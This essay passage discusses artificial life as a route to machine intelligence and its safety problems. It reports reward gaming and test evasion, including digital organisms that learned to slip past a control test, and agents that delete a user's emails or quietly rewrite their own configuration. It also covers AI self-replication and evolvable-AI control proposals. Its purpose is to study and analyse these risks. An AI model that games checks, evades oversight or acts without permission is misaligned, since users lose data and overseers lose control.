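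How much novelty a hybrid loses depends largely on what judges the results. In *Hyperagents*, a physics simulator tested how well each reward function worked. When the task was to make a robot raise its body as high as possible, the evolved agents almost always wrote rewards that taught it to jump, while the hand-adapted DGM often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. Likewise, a proof checker accepts any valid proof, however unnatural it looks. With an outside test of this kind, an odd-looking idea can survive because it works, although the test can't select an idea that no LLM would ever propose. When the model is also the judge, as in the Lenia experiments, nothing corrects its preferences.

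Some randomness can reduce the model's influence on the search. When the Picbreeder agents made a quarter of their selection steps at random, the archive became more varied and its pictures were no less recognisable. More randomness made the pictures harder to recognise.

Hybrids also count against the premise that deep learning won't absorb whatever is useful in artificial life. Researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind already use archives, stepping stones and populations. These ideas do seem to help, since the system in *Hyperagents* performed far worse without its archive. Both companies added them to models trained by gradient descent and kept everything else.

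### Has artificial life had a fair chance?

An advocate of pure artificial life can reply that nobody has paid to find out what it can do. Clune argued for spending more on his route in 2019, but the largest sums have gone elsewhere. Two new challengers to LLMs, Ineffable Intelligence (founded by David Silver) and AMI Labs (founded by Yann LeCun), have each raised more than $1 billion, and the established laboratories spend far more.

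The largest of the beach simulations by Bejjani and colleagues cost about $30 to run, at a rental price of around $3 an hour for an H100 chip. At that price, $1 billion would pay for about 33 million of them. Baid and colleagues at University College London wanted to try a richer world than Lenia but did not have enough computer memory.

Companies pay for some evolutionary work. Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team ran the experiments with self-replicating code, and researchers at Google DeepMind worked on *Habitats*. Sakana AI contributed to both the DGM and the Picbreeder replay. Lila Sciences, an American company that is automating laboratory research, hired Kenneth Stanley. The technology company Cognizant produced TerraLingua with the University of Texas. Much of this money goes to hybrids, while ecological simulations without an LLM depend largely on universities. Clune co-wrote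 both the DGM paper and *Hyperagents*.

Hybrids also cost more than they appear to. The $150,000 for the Picbreeder replay covered the use of Gemini but not its development, and the same is true of every experiment that pays for a model by the call. Artificial life research therefore gets a large hidden subsidy from deep learning, but only when it uses LLMs.

It is unclear whether small budgets explain artificial life's poor results. Deep learning also had little funding until it produced a striking result. In 2012 AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won over much of the field, trained for less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Artificial life has had better hardware for years without a comparable success, and several of its simulations levelled off long before they ran out of computing power.

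In its defence, artificial life has no public contest with an agreed score like the one AlexNet won, partly because its researchers distrust scores. Investors therefore have no agreed measure of progress to follow. Evolution may also need to run at a very large scale before it produces anything impressive, as it did on Earth.

Learning more would take far less than a billion dollars. If the cost grows in proportion to the size of the world, a beach a thousand times larger would cost about $30,000 to simulate, a fifth of what the Picbreeder team has spent on Gemini. A university could pay for a series of such runs, each ten times larger than the last and with more kinds of habitat, and measure what the creatures can do at each size. If their abilities rose steadily, that would support Clune's argument for more money, which has lacked evidence since 2019. If they still only walked inland to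 eat and back to the water to drink, it would be much harder to attribute their limited behavior to a lack of money.

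## Understanding and controlling an intelligence that nobody designed

If a larger and richer world produced clever creatures, their makers would still have to decide whether to trust them. Creatures shaped only by survival and reproduction would have no reason to share human aims. If they cooperated, they would do so with one another, because that helped them leave descendants.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer in 2026 that models trained on human text pick up values close enough to ordinary human ones that developers can "tweak" them into being honest and helpful. He thinks the industry may have "dodged a bullet" by selling these models first, rather than systems that learn only from their own experience. In OpenAI's early days, for example, researchers trained agents to race boats in a video game that gave points for hitting targets. The agents drove in circles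 collecting points instead of finishing the race.

Those agents learned by reinforcement learning, so Marblestone's argument distinguishes systems that begin with human text from systems that don't, rather than evolution from deep learning. It applies to David Silver's plan for learning from experience alone as much as to artificial life. It may apply less and less to LLMs as developers add more reinforcement learning after pretraining.

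### Passing the test without doing the task

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 stories about evolved programs that surprised the people running them. In many of them, populations evolved ways to score well that defeated the purpose of the score. Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that scored well by falling over. In another experiment, the evolutionary algorithm GenProg was repairing faulty software, and its test compared each candidate program's output with files containing the right answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate full marks.

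As in the boat race, somebody in each case wrote a score that left out part of what they wanted, so these failures are evidence of a problem with objectives in general. A third story is more worrying for artificial life in particular, because the organisms in it got around a control instead of a badly written score.

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. The population's rate stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Because the test environment always used the same inputs, the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain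 tasks sped up the organisms' reproduction, and they evolved to perform these only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could reproduce faster afterwards.

Ofria's test would fail if even one fast mutant got past it. A test that caught 99% of them would still miss about one in every hundred, and a large population soon produces a hundred. The method that finally worked tracked reproduction along each lineage and removed any organism about to outbreed its ancestors. None of the organisms understood that they were in a test, so this kind of evasion doesn't require intelligence.

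A collection of researchers' best stories can't show how often such surprises happen. But Lehman and colleagues think the most common surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels applied similar reasoning to present-day AI in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. For this, something must copy the systems, the copies must inherit differences, and some differences must make further copying more likely. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), modern models already meet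 these conditions, since developers copy them, alter them and reuse the ones that do well.

How dangerous this is depends on who controls the copying. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, systems spread through an open environment without anyone's permission, and the researchers expect cheating, parasitism and deception to follow, as the first two did in Tierra.

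They don't consider breeding entirely safe either. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers have bred animals for traits that don't help them escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might help it escape. Any imperfect control also selects most strongly for whatever gets around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The danger could arise well before AI reaches human-level intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

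The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists the paper's recommendations, which aim to interrupt the cycle of copying and selection. People would have to approve any step a system takes to deploy or host itself. Developers would record how they modified and merged models, and would test routinely for deception. Above all, humans would need complete, centralised control over reproduction, which is no longer possible for models whose weights are already public.

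*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes criteria that regulators could measure: whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether changes to its memory or tools persist, what produces those changes, what selects among them, and which resources, such as cloud computers, the system can reach. It also recommends that developers keep lineage records, which is similar to the remedy that worked for Ofria.

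The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that today's AI is domesticated. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues present as a step towards an ecosystem, selects its agents by their scores on benchmarks that people chose. He adds that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This is a good example of skill increasing without any drive to escape, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet. A chess program can only choose moves, so selection could never have favoured one that escaped.

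Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They agree that evolution didn't cause this copying but say the copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. A lineage of such systems would also have to keep itself running, and for now people do the maintenance. The agents in *OpenLife* could not earn enough to pay for their own computing.

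Boudry's defence of current AI counts against artificial life. He argues that a drive for self-preservation has to be programmed in or come from thousands of generations of blind selection, and an ecological simulation works by blind selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems evolving without human supervision could be a grave danger, and in *What Does AI Want?* Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. So the two sides disagree about how close today's models are to evolving in this way, but both would expect selfish behaviour from a pure form of artificial life. An evolutionary algorithm with a human-written score is closer to breeding than to blind selection.

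### Surprise and prediction

An open-ended system is valuable because it produces things its makers didn't foresee, but this also means they can't easily predict what it will do. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains the difficulty by distinguishing what the experimenter wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agent pursues. In ordinary training, the reward usually expresses what the experimenter wants directly, whereas in an open-ended search it is more like a guess about which conditions might eventually lead there. For example, natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results.

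People have departed from what selection rewarded. They enjoy sex but use birth control, and they eat more sugar than is good for them. Ecoffet and colleagues consider some of these departures fortunate, because a society devoted only to producing offspring would have little room for art, justice or friendship. By the same reasoning, the makers of an evolved intelligence might hope that it too would depart from what selection had rewarded, but they would have no say in what it came to value instead.

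Hughes and colleagues write that open-ended systems are "increasingly unpredictable by design". This follows from the novelty half of their definition. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, conclude that nobody can certify such a system once and for all. They write Rₜ(A) for the harm that an observer expects at time t from a product A, and ε for the most harm that is acceptable. Certification fails if, for some later times t′ and t* with t < t′ < t*,

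Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε

For example, an inspector might approve next month's designs even though a design due next year will exceed the limit. Both estimates are made at time t, so the formula, taken literally, covers only the easier case, in which the inspector already expects the later design to be dangerous. A harm that the estimate misses would be worse. Unpredictable products needn't be harmful, and Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability don't by themselves imply a failure of alignment with human values.

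By the learnability half of the definition, an inspector who keeps studying the system gets better at predicting it, so continuous inspection could work where a single certificate would not. People would have to keep up, though, and a simulation can run through thousands of generations overnight. Hughes and colleagues argue that once people can't follow what a system produces, it is no longer safe, and by their definition no longer open-ended for those people. They would prefer systems that explain what they produce and point out the important surprises. Steering is a separate problem, because a system without an objective has no score to correct.

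Clune worries that success could be sudden. A combination of parts might start an open-ended process with no more computing power than earlier failed attempts used, and the first scientist to succeed might not realize it until afterwards. He also fears that if violent competition were the fastest way to evolve intelligence, or if people merely thought so, somebody would use it despite the danger. He still published his proposal, partly because he thought society would pursue the fastest path anyway and should prepare for it.

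Unpredictable behavior is easier to accept when it stays within known limits. Nobody can reliably predict AlphaGo's next move, but it will be a move in Go. Similarly, makers could let an evolved creature surprise them inside a world whose boundary they understood.

### Closed worlds, small brains and readable networks

Artificial life has an advantage in containment because its creatures can evolve without the internet, human users or any other contact with the real world. Tierra's programs were written in a language that only Ray's simulated computer could run, so a copy on any other machine would have been inert data. An LLM agent, by contrast, is useful mainly because it can read email and run programs.

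How well a simulated world contains its creatures depends on the software that runs it. The program that deleted the answer files damaged something outside its task, even though it was nowhere near intelligent. Good engineering can prevent much of such damage. The larger difficulty is that a creature that never leaves its world can't do much for anyone outside it. Clune expects a general intelligence to evolve in simulation and then move into a robot that works among people. Containment would still be worthwhile because it would give researchers time to study the intelligence first, but someone would eventually have to decide whether to let it out.

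Current artificial life experiments aren't dangerous, because the evolved foragers have tiny brains and can't learn from experience. But that doesn't make artificial life a safer route to machine intelligence, since the risk would no longer be low if the route succeeded.

Evolved networks might also be easier to understand. If larger evolved brains were as orderly as the skull network that people bred on Picbreeder, researchers might be able to find and correct a harmful tendency. This is the most interesting of the replies, but a motive is much harder to find than a feature that anyone can see in a picture. Gradient descent can also produce some of the same order.

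Trained models also misbehave, so the difference is one of degree. Sheth and colleagues describe an LLM agent, running on a system called OpenClaw, that began deleting its user's emails after the instruction to ask first had dropped out of its working memory. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's configuration file, and its user didn't notice the change in behaviour for two weeks. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that when agents rewrite themselves, successive updates can weaken a safety constraint even as performance improves.

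*Instrumental succession* argues that when trained models appear to protect themselves, they are more plausibly imitating people in their training data than acting on a drive of their own. If that's right, models have picked up bad examples from human text along with roughly human values. Imitated self-protection can still do damage, but it depends on context, and developers can train against it without working against the process that produced the model. In an evolved creature, self-preservation would have helped every one of its ancestors, and trying to breed it out would run into the problem Ofria had. So a creature from an ecological simulation looks riskier than a trained model of equal ability. A hybrid that starts from an LLM should fall in between, depending on how much of its behaviour comes from selection.

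### Recognising an unfamiliar intelligence

In Clune's example, a scientist creates an intelligence without knowing it. Such ignorance is a safety problem, but it could also keep the research from progressing. Researchers have to decide which simulated worlds to enlarge, run for longer or abandon. If they can't tell which worlds contain promising minds, they can't build on their successes.

The usual tests of AI would be of little use, because a creature that senses only food, water and four directions can't read a question or write a program. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design new but could never learn the principles behind them, so the system is open-ended only for an observer who can learn them, such as an engineering student. Someone watching a strange enough simulation would be in the mouse's position, and might mistake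 intelligent activity for noise.

The habits of the field make this more likely. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers tend to treat surprising behaviour as an obstacle, fix the bug and restart the experiment. That is often the right response, as it was with the deleted files, but it would also remove a clever behaviour that looked like a fault. Using a language model to judge the behaviour brings back human categories. If researchers keep only the worlds whose creatures seem clever to them, they will select for familiar kinds of intelligence, which defeats the purpose if they want an alien one.

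Clune points out that animals suffered enormously during the evolution of human intelligence, and asks whether it would be right to run an algorithm in which simulated creatures suffered similarly. Researchers who couldn't recognise a mind in their simulation probably wouldn't notice that it was suffering.

The only thing researchers know about such creatures is what they need to survive, and this offers a partial solution. An experimenter could change the world within a single lifetime, too quickly for selection to help, and see which creatures cope. If someone reversed the compass on the simulated beach, today's foragers would probably walk inland when thirsty and die there, because they couldn't learn that the directions had changed. A creature that tried another way and found the water would show some intelligence, whatever its concepts were like. But the test would miss any intelligence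 not used for staying alive.
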